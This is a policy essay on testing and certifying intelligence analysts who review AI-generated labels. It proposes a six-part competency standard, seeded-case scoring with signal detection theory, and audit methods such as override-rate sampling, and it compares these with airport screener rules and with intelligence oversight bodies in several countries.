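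Managers have a separate duty to develop performance measures and explain them to analysts. The document lists accuracy as one possible measure of the intelligence process. Under that provision, an agency could count how many wrong labels its reviewers catch, although IALEIA does not suggest this.

### Do agencies agree on what an analyst should be able to do?

Directive 610 covers the competencies of people who work in US intelligence. *Competencies of Intelligence Community Employees*, a post by the Federation of American Scientists, describes several standards that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence first issued under the directive in 2008. Agencies are supposed to use these standards to qualify, train, evaluate and promote employees.

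One of these standards expects staff below senior level to seek out other points of view, devise new methods when the established ones fail, and show intellectual integrity. An employee with intellectual integrity "does not alter judgments in the face of social or political pressure". This matters for reviewers under pressure from their superiors, as Lavender's reviewers were. But a supervisor who assesses integrity once a year learns little about how an analyst handles the 300th flag of a shift. FAS doubted that more than a small fraction of the workforce came close to meeting these high expectations.

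Obradovic and Black (2024), in *Standardization of the Intelligence Analyst Workforce and Education*, reviewed 42 guidance documents from ODNI and individual agencies to identify the knowledge, skills and other attributes that agencies consider essential when they hire and promote analysts. They could not find a single set of core competencies that was valid across all the agencies. Agencies often used different terms for similar skills, and their guidelines often did not reflect ODNI's guidance or explain what analysts at each level of proficiency should be able to do. New documents kept repeating the same goals with no reference to what earlier efforts had achieved.

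Obradovic and Black used six core competencies from their earlier research with analysts and supervisors as a benchmark: analytical writing, critical thinking, communication, collaboration, project management and basic technology. They then compared the documents with programmes at 48 academic institutions. The programmes had become more standardised, but prioritised specialised skills over the core ones. Some analysts have only a five-day introductory course and work alongside colleagues with graduate degrees.

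The study covers guidance documents, while most agencies' in-house training is classified, so analysts may share more skills than the documents suggest. Still, the finding complicates efforts to set a common standard for reviewers. If one agency's "critical thinking" includes questioning a tool's output and another's does not, a certificate from the first may mean little to the second. Agreement is possible, at least within one country's analytic community. IALEIA notes that Canada's association of intelligence analysts has established common competencies, with proficiency levels for each.

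### An Air Force training plan

Military training plans are much more specific, because they list what each trainee must learn. The US Air Force's *Cyber Intelligence Analyst Career Field Education and Training Plan* (2026), which took effect on 10 April, covers analysts who work with intercepted communications and computer network data, piece together targets' routines and write intelligence reports. It contains hundreds of learning outcomes, but none covers judging whether an individual AI output is correct. The table shows the closest ones.

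| Learning outcome | Level | Formal training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell apart AI, automation and augmentation | Basic | Knowledge |
| Describe common biases and show how they affect analysis | Basic | Knowledge with some performance |
| Apply directives on analytic standards, including 203 and 206 | Basic | Performance |
| Check intrusion alerts against network traffic | Intermediate | None listed |
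| Test whether an automated solution meets mission requirements | Advanced | None listed |

Checking an intrusion alert is the task most like reviewing a flag. When software warns of a possible break-in, the analyst examines the network traffic to see whether the warning is right. This is a good model for review because the analyst goes back to the underlying evidence. But network traffic often contains what the analyst needs to test the alert, whereas the mechanic's phone records do not show his job. Testing an automated solution is a different skill, because a tool can meet its requirements overall and still be wrong about one person.

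A trainee who has completed "performance" training may still not be ready for the job. The Air Force explains that the code for this training means the trainee performed the task to the satisfaction of the course, but may not meet "field requirements for speed and accuracy". Speed and accuracy matter most to someone with a long queue of flags.

The plan also has 11 core tasks, which trainers certify as "go" or "no go" when analysts move up a level. Most cover areas such as the chain of command, communication and protecting classified information. The only core task in the analysis section is to follow the organisation's writing standards. The Air Force therefore certifies that analysts can present a conclusion properly, but not that they can tell whether a machine's conclusion is right. A separate online programme tests knowledge at the end of each module, but trainees can retake the tests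 as often as they need.

The Air Force plan describes a more promising test, a certification that the Pentagon is developing for analysts who combine several kinds of intelligence. Its second level, which was in trial use in April, will test how candidates apply tradecraft standards across several scenarios. A scenario could easily include a wrong label or a misleading summary, though the plan mentions neither. The Air Force does not require certification for any of its intelligence specialties. The plan also covers only one specialty, and other services or classified unit training may cover AI output in more depth.

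### Revising the standards for AI

A modest revision of Directive 203 could close some of the gaps by requiring a report to identify any judgement about a person that software made first, give the measured error rate for similar people, and state clearly if nobody has measured it. The Biden White House's 2024 rule on warning readers about analysis based solely on AI is a partial precedent. The revision would need to go further, because an analyst who edits one sentence of a draft can argue that the analysis is no longer based solely on AI. It would need to cover labels in databases as well as finished reports. Even then, the revision would help readers judge a report but would not make reviewers better at catching mistakes.

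The director of national intelligence is legally required to maintain up-to-date policies on how agencies buy, build, use and share AI tools, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, an unofficial copy of the statute with a summary. The agencies' public guidance, listed on the *AI Ethics* page, includes an ethics framework and interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Judging by their titles, these documents are mainly about governing AI systems rather than testing the analysts who use them.

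In March 2026, ODNI was developing a policy framework and accompanying standards to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other technology, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* (2026) reported that the year's work had already led to policy standards for using AI in cyber defence. ODNI may therefore have finished part of the framework by then, but it is unclear whether it has issued all of it. Neither description suggests that the framework will revise analytic tradecraft or set a test for reviewers.

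The plans may also have changed since March. Tulsi Gabbard was then the director, but by October Jay Clayton held the post and had also taken charge of AI policy at the White House, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An undated ODNI notice states that intelligence community policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction", but does not specify which policies will change.

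The Pentagon, which employs many of the country's intelligence analysts, is expanding its use of AI before it has resolved its workforce problems. Its January 2026 strategy prioritizes speed, and officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. In October, *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found workforce problems in the department's efforts to use AI responsibly and recommended that it address them. The recommendation applies to the whole department, so acting on it would not necessarily produce a test for the analysts who review labels.

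## What should a competency standard for reviewers contain, and how could it be tested?

A competency standard is a written statement of what a person in a role must know and be able to do, and how an assessor checks it. Existing standards for intelligence analysts do not test whether a reviewer can spot a wrong label. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, George Ellison (2026), of the University of Lancashire's Centre for Intelligence Studies, argues that every analyst needs to be a competent user of AI outputs, while only specialists need to learn to build the tools.

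### Users and builders

Ellison wants analysts to be able to answer three sets of questions about a tool:

- What kinds of questions can it address, and does the decision-maker need those answers?
- What data did its developers train it on, and do they resemble the data in this case?
- What does its output represent (a description, an estimate, a classification or evidence of a cause), and what limits its reliability?

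To assess the mechanic's "associate" label, a reviewer would need to know that the tool detects patterns of contact but not the reasons for them, that the label is a statistical classification rather than something anyone observed, and whether the training data included many tradesmen.

A companion essay, *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), adds that such estimates are more accurate for the average of a group than for any individual in it. Even if 70 of 100 people with a score of 70% are associates, the reviewer cannot tell from the score who the other 30 are, and has to work out whether the mechanic is one of them.

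Ellison expects some outputs to need little extra training. When software does something an analyst could have done by hand, such as transcribing a call, staff can compare a sample of its work with their own. An estimate that no analyst could have produced unaided is harder to evaluate. The mechanic's file could contain both kinds of output. Someone who knows the dialect can check the transcript, but nobody can recompute by hand a score based on millions of phone records.

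Others think analysts need deeper technical skills. *Emergent Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal (2025), expects officers to understand "the underlying processes". DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts* describes a growing view in the US intelligence community that analysts must understand how models work and learn to train them. Praescient Analytics, a contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, considers analysts more valuable if they can write a short Python script to reformat phone numbers.

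In the phone number example, software may miss a match or create a false one if the numbers are formatted differently in two datasets, and a reviewer who can search the raw records could notice. But no script would reveal that the mechanic repairs cars. Ellison also argues that many developers are trained so narrowly that they overlook their own tools' limits.

In the aircraft experiments, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but AI background did not explain the difference, so the experiments do not establish how much AI knowledge reviewers need. A sensible minimum is that reviewers can interpret error rates and retrieve source records, while programming is left to specialists. Ellison's essays do not test whether analysts who can answer the three sets of questions catch more wrong labels, so a standard also needs to test what reviewers do in practice.

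### A draft standard in six parts

The new draft standard below draws on Ellison's questions, the legal tests for reviewers, and the failures seen in experiments and real operations. No agency has adopted it, and nobody has yet tested whether people who meet it perform better in live work.

| Competency | Observable behaviour | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rates and data limits | Estimates how many similar flags are correct and names groups the tool handles badly | Calculate precision from a base rate and error rates, then pick out files unlike the training data |
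| Checking the source | Opens the original record and separates what it shows from what the label adds | Files with a mistranslation, a reused phone number or a missing record |
| Language and culture | Interprets the words as the people concerned would, or refers the file to someone who can | Audio and posts marked by native speakers, some of them outside the candidate's knowledge |
| Necessity and proportionality | Opens the least intrusive record likely to answer the question, and stops once it does | A file with many available records, scored on both the answer and the records opened |
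| Recording reasons | Writes down the evidence that decided the case and what is still unknown | A second analyst tries to reconstruct the decision from the note |
| Authority to refuse | Rejects or holds a doubtful flag under pressure | A timed exercise in which an actor playing a supervisor demands approval |

A good exam question on error rates would give candidates the figures for the earlier search of 10 million people and ask what share of the flags were correct. A candidate who answers 99.9% has confused the tool's overall accuracy with its precision, which was under 1%.

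The source-checking test should include labels that the original record supports, labels that it contradicts, and labels that can't be judged from that record alone. For the last group, the candidate should ask for the missing record. Without this group, the test would reward candidates for always reaching a verdict, even when they lack the evidence for one.

A general language certificate is not enough for the third competency. An analyst who reads formal Arabic well may not follow the mechanic's dialect, or know whether customers in that town usually pay in cash. Assessors should give more credit for referring an unfamiliar file to a colleague than for a confident wrong answer. Referral only works if the agency employs people with the right knowledge and gives them time to help.

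Reading a record is necessary if the reviewer needs it to answer the question, and proportionate if the answer justifies the intrusion. Both requirements can conflict with thorough checking. A candidate who reads all of the mechanic's messages may correctly clear him, but checking a business register would have cleared him with far less intrusion. Assessors should therefore score both the answer and the intrusion on the same file. If they tested the two separately, a candidate could pass one exercise by reading everything and the other by reading almost nothing.

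An article in The Cipher Brief also supports recording reasons, arguing that the main product of AI-assisted analysis should be a record of how analysts reached an assessment, not just the assessment itself. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a 2026 essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University recommends identifying which contributions came from AI and describing the prompts that produced them.

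However, Dstl points out that long experience can give people an intuition, or "practical wisdom", that is hard to express in logical terms. An analyst may sense that a message is innocent before being able to say why. A fair rule would let reviewers put a flag on hold because of such a feeling, but require specific evidence to uphold a flag. The note would then protect people from unexplained suspicion without forcing analysts to invent reasons for doubt.

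Testing whether reviewers have the authority to refuse partly means testing their employer, because passing an exam does not give a reviewer the power to overrule the software. B., the Lavender reviewer, might have passed every knowledge test and still lacked that power. An agency should therefore also have to show that managers do not routinely overturn refusals or punish the reviewers who make them.

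*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two ways to assess such competencies. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether overseers have learned about their tendency to trust AI too much. A researcher running an empirical test would observe whether overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap but can lead auditors to certify oversight that does not work, while empirical tests need specialist staff and may not transfer from one job to another. For this draft standard, a written exam could test much of the knowledge of error rates, but testing the other parts requires candidates to work through files.

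### Scoring reviewers with seeded cases

An assessor can test a reviewer by placing seeded cases, which have known answers, among real ones. A fair test needs both correct and wrong flags. If every seeded flag were wrong, a reviewer could get full marks by rejecting everything. An opinion piece on the AI Act in The Parliament Magazine similarly calls for tests of whether people can use good algorithmic advice and ignore or correct poor advice.

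Psychologists score this kind of test with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish two things and how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses it to explain why overseers miss warning signs. The causes include poorly designed screens, too little time and inadequate training.

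Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. The last two rows of the table apply their results to the earlier search of 10 million people, which produced 90 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct flags accepted | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Ability to tell them apart (d′) | About 1.8 | About 2.0 |
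| Tendency | Leans towards accepting | Leans towards rejecting |
| Correct flags kept in the search | 81 of 90 | About 68 of 90 |
| Wrong flags upheld in the search | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The d′ score (pronounced "d-prime") treats each file as leaving the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Correct flags usually leave a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The score is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, measured in standard deviations, a common unit of spread. A reviewer who cannot tell the groups apart scores 0, and one who scores 3 seldom confuses them.

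The calculation converts each acceptance rate into a position on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. It usually assumes both groups have the same spread. For reviewer A, 90% corresponds to 1.28 and 30% to −0.52, so d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), or 1.8. For reviewer B, d′ is 0.67 − (−1.28), or about 2.0.

The two reviewers have similar ability and differ mainly in how much suspicion they require before accepting a flag. If A became as strict as B and accepted only 10% of wrong flags, A would accept about 70% of the correct ones, compared with B's 75%. An agency can instruct reviewers to require more or less suspicion, but improving their ability may require training or better evidence.

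Because their thresholds differ, A would keep about 13 more people of real interest than B in the search but uphold 2,000 more wrong flags. The agency should choose the threshold openly instead of leaving it to each reviewer's temperament. A pass mark based only on d′ would hide that choice, so a standard should set separate limits on accepting wrong flags and rejecting correct ones.

Small tests also leave considerable uncertainty. If A accepts 30 of 100 wrong flags and B accepts 10, the 95% confidence intervals for their true rates are about 22% to 40% for A and 6% to 17% for B. The test therefore shows fairly clearly that A accepts more wrong flags, but it cannot show that B has greater ability, because each d′ score could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction. Confirming a difference in d′ as small as theirs would take around 1,600 cases of each kind per reviewer.

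That uncertainty also affects pass marks. Suppose an agency wanted 95% confidence that a reviewer accepts fewer than 10% of wrong flags. If the test contained 100 wrong flags, the agency could pass only candidates who accepted four or fewer. Many good reviewers would fail by chance, so the agency might lengthen the test rather than lower the standard.

The mix of cases matters as much as their number. B's 10 errors could all involve tradesmen whose phone records look like an accomplice's, while the 90 successes involved reused phone numbers and obvious mistranslations. B would then have a respectable score despite failing every case like the mechanic's. Beck and colleagues found a similar gap between simple and difficult errors in their emissions experiment. Assessors should report results for each kind of error and set a minimum score for the difficult ones.

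Testing reviewers only with cases seeded into live work would take a long time. If one file in 50 is a test and each file takes 10 minutes, a reviewer needs about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of work, to see 200 seeded cases. It would be more practical to certify individuals with a concentrated exam and use occasional seeded cases to check whether they work as carefully when they do not know they are being assessed.

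### How airports test X-ray screeners

Airport security already works this way. Screeners decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless from its X-ray image, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might never see one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag.

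As it stood in January 2020, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) required the system to present test images to screeners without warning, show them afterwards whether they had caught each one, and store each person's results for at least 12 months.

Since January 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required new X-ray screeners to pass a theory test or panel interview, a practical test, and a standardised test with images of varying difficulty to be certified. An outside body that certifies screeners must be independent of their employers and instructors, although a certified instructor may run the practical test with the authority's approval. Screeners who do not pass recertification within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, lose permission to do the work.

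The 2015 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires X-ray screeners to recertify at least every three years. They must also complete at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, unless they receive enough test images on the job. An intelligence agency could copy nearly all of this structure, including withdrawing permission from those who fail, because a certificate isn't meaningful if reviewers can fail a test and keep approving flags.

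The same text's rules for explosive detection dogs offer another model. They require the authorities to approve the dog and handler individually and as a team, for no more than 12 months at a time, and to test them in simulations of each area where they will work. A reviewer and their software also work as a pair, so a certificate could name the tool and the type of label, and expire when a major update changes the mistakes the tool makes. Someone certified to check face matches would not automatically be qualified to judge whether a post supports violence.

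Airport tests also have weaknesses. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 51 screeners rated 600 test images from a European airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images in which the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without being good at detecting real threats.

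Fictional intelligence files could have the same problem. An analyst who searches for a made-up mechanic and finds no tax record, old address or relatives may guess that he does not exist. Test designers would have to create matching records in every system the reviewer might consult. They would also have to withdraw the file as soon as the reviewer decides, before another program treats the fictional suspect as real or a colleague starts an investigation.

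Many airports also judge screeners by the share of test threats they catch, which averaged 88% at the airport in the study. Used alone, that score would reward someone who sent every bag for a search. At an airport, a false alarm usually causes a few minutes' delay, but an intelligence reviewer who upholds a wrong flag may leave a damaging label in someone's file for years.

Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, because they become more inclined to say no. Reviewers may therefore accept a larger share of correct flags in a classroom test where half the flags are correct than in a live queue where fewer than 1% are. If the tool is usually right, reviewers may instead become too ready to say yes. Seeding live work with test cases can reveal these changes, but adding many would alter the mix of correct and incorrect flags that the test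 is meant to reproduce.

The exam also has to be reliable. CASRA's datasheet for an exam it developed, *Competency assessment test for X-ray screeners* (2019), reports a reliability score above 0.85, where the maximum is usually 1, so the questions rank candidates fairly consistently. The score does not show that high scorers catch more real threats. To find out, an agency would need to compare exam results with performance on seeded cases.

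### What face examiners add

Forensic face examiners compare photographs in detail, often for criminal cases. Their work is closer to intelligence review than baggage screening is, because it concerns a person's identity and allows more time. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018) tested professionals and students on 20 difficult pairs of faces with known answers.

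Each person's score measured how reliably they rated matching pairs as more alike than non-matching ones. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect performance 1. The median was 0.93 for examiners, 0.87 for reviewers trained to make quicker comparisons, and 0.68 for students. Professional skill in this task is therefore real and measurable, but individual scores varied widely, so a job title is a poor substitute for testing the person.

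Training may not be the cause of the examiners' advantage, since people with a talent for faces may choose or keep such jobs. Towler and colleagues (2019) tested four courses in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* Courses lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of trainees thought they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains that were inconsistent across tests. An agency might therefore do better to select reviewers by testing them, and should not use trainees' satisfaction as evidence that a course works.

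### Labels without a known answer

Tests in both fields depend on known correct answers. In intelligence work, identity matches also have a known correct answer, but the label "associate of a suspect" often does not, and the interpretation of a post containing the word *shahid* may never have one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* identifies the lack of a clear right answer as a basic obstacle to testing human oversight.

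Many closed intelligence cases would be unreliable answer keys for testing reviewers. If officers watched the mechanic because of his label, they would probably record more contacts between him and his customer, and the file would then appear to support the label. Ellison warns more generally that later events cannot prove an estimate right, since events may match the estimate by chance or because people acted on it. A file that analysts closed for lack of evidence does not prove that the person was innocent either.

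Fictional cases avoid part of this problem because the author decides who the mechanic is, but the author can't decide how much evidence a fair reviewer should need. Before the test, a panel of specialists could each judge every file independently, without seeing the software's label. Where they agree, assessors can score the candidate's verdict. Where they disagree, "unresolved" may be the best answer, and assessors should score whether the candidate found the relevant evidence, considered an innocent reading and recorded the doubt.

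Panel members can share blind spots, especially if they all come from the same agency. A panel judging posts in Arabic should include people who know the community in question, and some members should come from outside the team being tested. Even then, a high score would show agreement with informed people rather than proven accuracy. An agency that reports results should separate agreement from accuracy, or 90% agreement on political posts will look as reliable as 90% accuracy on face matches.

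### Does training reduce automation bias?

Training can help, but the evidence is limited. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), the follow-up experiment in which adding a second student did not reduce errors, also tested training. Explaining automation bias and the mistakes it causes reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Similar training might help an analyst reject the mechanic's label, but not help them notice the real accomplice, whom the software ranked 400th.

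Training reviewers with a system that sometimes fails may work better than warning them that it can fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people controlled a simulated industrial process using fault-diagnosis software. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who had not, though still not completely. The result justifies trying the method, but the study was small and its task was far from intelligence analysis, so we cannot assume that the method will work on contextual labels.

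Reviewers who learn a tool only by using it can misjudge how far to trust it. CSET describes research in which drivers who learned assisted-driving features only through use began to misuse or misunderstand them after a few encounters. In another study, drivers who started with a more capable system tended to carry their trust over to others that might be less capable. Similarly, an analyst could trust a crude relationship classifier too much after months with an excellent translation tool. Agencies should therefore introduce each tool with examples of its own failures, including plausible-looking errors that a reviewer cannot detect from the screen alone.

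The wider organisation also shapes what people learn. CSET compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, and concludes that the Army's approach favoured trust in the system while the Navy's favoured human judgement. The services differed in doctrine, procedures, training and certification, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. It suggests, however, that teaching reviewers to question software will achieve little if their daily orders reward quick approval.

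Practice works best when people find out whether they were right. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need initial and regular computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection rates. An X-ray trainee can learn the answer at once, see the weapon and try another image. Intelligence analysts seldom get such quick feedback, so agencies would have to build it into fictional cases. After a mistake, the trainee should see which record would have changed the decision and how to find it.

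### Losing the ability to work without AI

Skills can also fade when software does more of the work. The earlier finding that clinicians became worse at detecting tumours without AI comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors carried out without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and differences between the patients may explain some of the decline.

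Nobody has published an equivalent measurement for intelligence analysts. Pfaff raises skill deterioration as a concern and adds that AI may reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn to reason. Failing to learn a skill could be a bigger problem than forgetting it. An experienced analyst who stops translating intercepts may lose some fluency, but a new recruit who has only edited machine translations may never develop it. Comparing the recruit's scores over time would show no decline, because the recruit never had the skill.

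A standard should therefore test candidates both with and without the software. The unaided exam would test whether they can still interpret a message or trace a relationship from the original records, and the assisted exam would test whether they can use a good tool without being misled by its mistakes. Agencies could maintain unaided skills by sending analysts some files without AI output. If one file in 20 came this way, an analyst who spends 10 minutes on each file would handle two or three of them a day. This would slow the queue slightly, and a supervisor could use some of those files to give junior analysts the mentoring that Pfaff fears they will miss.

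## How can an overseer tell whether human review is working?

A reviewer who passes an exam can still work carelessly on a busy day, so an overseer, such as the agency's compliance office or an outside inspector, has to check the actual decisions. Without watching reviewers work, the overseer can measure how often they overrule the software, how long they take, whether they agree with each other, what happened to the cases later, and how many relevant people the software never flagged. Overseers are most likely to misread the figures that are easiest to collect.

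### Two offices that reject 2%

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. Suppose two offices each review 10,000 labels and reject 200, an override rate of 2%.

| | Office A | Office B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels from the software | 250 | 3,000 |
| Labels the reviewers rejected | 200 | 200 |
| Rejections that were right | 190 | 190 |
| Wrong labels the reviewers accepted | 60 | 2,810 |
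| Errors to expect in a random sample of 300 accepted labels | About 2 | About 86 |

Reviewers catch 76% of the mistakes in Office A, which has accurate software, and 6% in Office B, which has poor software. An auditor could not detect this difference by reading every rejection, because 95% of rejections are right in both offices. The auditor needs someone else to examine a random sample of the labels that reviewers accepted. At 10 minutes a file, 300 files take 50 hours. Finding 86 errors in Office B's sample would put the true error rate among its accepted labels between about 24% and 34%, with 95% confidence, while finding two in Office A's would put its rate below 2.5%.

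Like any second reviewer, the auditor needs to work blind to the earlier conclusions and with an extra source, or the audit will repeat the original mistakes. The auditor should separately count files that remain unresolved, such as the *shahid* post.

The override rate is more informative if the overseer knows how often the software is wrong. If 30% of labels are wrong and reviewers reject only 2%, at least 28% must be wrong labels that they accepted. In the earlier search of 10 million people, more than 99% of flags were wrong, so a 2% override rate there would prove that review was failing. A high override rate can also be ambiguous. Staff who screened EU air passengers discarded 84% of matches in 2018, either because they checked carefully and the matches were poor or because they dismissed matches out of habit. The overseer would need to check a sample of the discarded matches to find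 out which.

### Time, agreement and later events

A very short review time can show that the reviewer could not have checked the file properly, but a long one is little evidence of careful reading. A log of the records each reviewer opened is more useful. If reviewers could soundly clear a tradesman only by checking the business register, and the log shows that nobody opened it for any of 400 files, they had no sound basis for clearing any tradesmen in those files.

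Two reviewers can agree on most files by chance. If each accepts 95% of labels at random, without reading them, they will agree on 90.5% of files. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two reviewers agreed on 92% of files, their kappa would be (92 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.16, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Even a kappa near 1 would not show that they were right, since both may have lacked the same record.

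An overseer can learn more by assigning files to analysts at random. If one analyst then upholds 60% of several hundred flags and a colleague upholds 20%, differences between their cases cannot explain the gap, so at least one of them is applying the wrong standard.

Later events are an unreliable basis for auditing contextual labels, just as they are for grading reviewers' exams. Patel writes in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (July 2026) that when a flagged person never attacks, nobody can know whether the flag was wrong or something prevented the attack. Even for identity matches, later evidence is one-sided, because an agency follows up on the people it keeps on file and seldom learns more about those it clears.

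### Sampling the people nobody flagged

None of these measures covers omission errors. An auditor has to look for those in records the software passed over, and needs very large samples when misses are rare.

In the earlier search of 1,000 contacts of known suspects, the software flagged nine of the 10 people of real interest. The tenth was among the 990 contacts it did not flag. An auditor who reads 100 of those 990 at random has a 10% chance of coming across that person. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 941, nearly all the contacts the software was meant to save staff from reading.

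In the search of 10 million, the software missed 10 people. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 unflagged records and finds no misses. If the rate of misses were p, the chance of finding none in 3,000 records would be (1 − p) to the power of 3,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 divided by 3,000, or one in 1,000. The auditor can therefore rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, but a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about 10,000 missed people. The auditor would need to read about 2.6 million records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 misses.

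Auditors could concentrate on people who scored just below the threshold. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold added about 40,000 people, including five of the missing 10. Auditors who sampled only that group would need to review about 18,000 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. That would still take 3,000 hours and intrude on thousands of uninvolved people, and it would provide no information about the other five, who had lower scores.

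It takes less work to start from known cases and check whether the software flagged them. Suppose informants, police or foreign partners independently identified 20 people of interest whose records were in the data, and the software had flagged 18 of them. Its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%, and nobody would have to open an uninvolved person's file. This estimate could be too high, because people whom informants can expose may also be easier for software to find.

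### British criteria and British inspections

*Human review*, a set of audit criteria from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks for several of these checks. Organisations should document how many decisions they sample and how they select them, set a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance, and report the results to senior managers. They should give reviewers a manageable caseload and log every override with the reason for it. They also need a way to re-review decisions in case of "one rogue human reviewer". The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option, which resembles using seeded cases.

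An organisation that kept only the override log would miss Office B's problem. The sampling plan could expose it if the sample included accepted outputs, but the ICO lets the organisation set the sample size and pass mark. The criteria also refer to the UK GDPR, while the intelligence services follow a separate part of data protection law. An agency could still adopt the criteria voluntarily.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects how British agencies use their surveillance powers. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, published in December 2025, IPCO carried out 36 inspections of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence in 2024. It also defined its "Scope of Interest" in AI, which now guides inspections and includes tools that analyse data obtained through surveillance powers. Members of its Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, joined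 inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, mainly to give technical advice and to learn. The report's chapter on technology explains how IPCO intends to oversee AI, but contains no results from testing analysts' decisions.

IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) deals more directly with the reviewer's work. Like the framework by Janjeva and colleagues, on which it builds, it asks whether people can feasibly inspect the volume of results. It also asks whether the people who use the results understand the model's limitations, and whether everyone involved is "suitably trained and certified". Lavender's operators would have struggled to answer these questions satisfactorily. However, the questions have no right or wrong answers and do not represent IPCO's policy.

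British oversight may also have a gap in checking accuracy. IPCO states that it has no functions relating to data protection compliance, but a duty to keep labels accurate would normally come from data protection law. An inspector could therefore approve the agency's handling of the mechanic's message without checking whether the label "associate" was true.

### Overseers in other countries

*Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), a notice by the Dutch review committee CTIVD about its Report 86, concludes that the civilian service AIVD and the military service MIVD are developing and using AI faster than they are introducing safeguards and teaching staff about AI. The uses include summarising texts and mapping networks, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch watchdog warns intelligence services AIVD and MIVD* (2026).

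ANP's *CTIVD* (2026), a news agency report, adds that the Dutch intelligence services lack sufficient insight into the AI they develop and use. Joop's *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*, citing the Dutch broadcaster NOS, reports that the services have no central overview of this AI, which makes it hard for the CTIVD to judge whether they follow the rules. An auditor cannot draw a random sample from a tool that nobody has listed, so the services first need an inventory of their AI tools.

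The title of the services' reply, AIVD and MIVD's *Beleidsreactie van de CTIVD op rapport nr. 86* (2026), describes the CTIVD's investigation as exploratory. The findings the committee highlighted concern controls and knowledge, not how often analysts accept a wrong label. An older CTIVD progress report listed random samples of how the services' data reduction system and automated metadata analysis worked in practice, but those samples tested systems rather than reviewers. The CTIVD's future role is in dispute. Nieuws.nl's *Kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026) reports that the CTIVD and the TIB, which assesses requests to use special powers, called a proposed intelligence law "not in balance", partly because it would reduce oversight.

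Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) announced a government-wide study in *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). NSIRA can see everything the departments hold except Cabinet secrets, and it told ministers that the review might include independent inspections of technical systems. The study is meant to provide a baseline for later reviews and appears to be unfinished. *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* (Bronskill, 2026) describes a separate NSIRA report on online intelligence gathering by the armed forces. In that report, NSIRA accepted that the military could lawfully collect public information but found its privacy policy and oversight inadequate, which is mainly a finding about rules.

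New Zealand's inspector-general has so far used only public information in published work on AI. Australia's inspector-general can compel documents and testimony, and so has the legal means to re-examine a sample of analysts' decisions.

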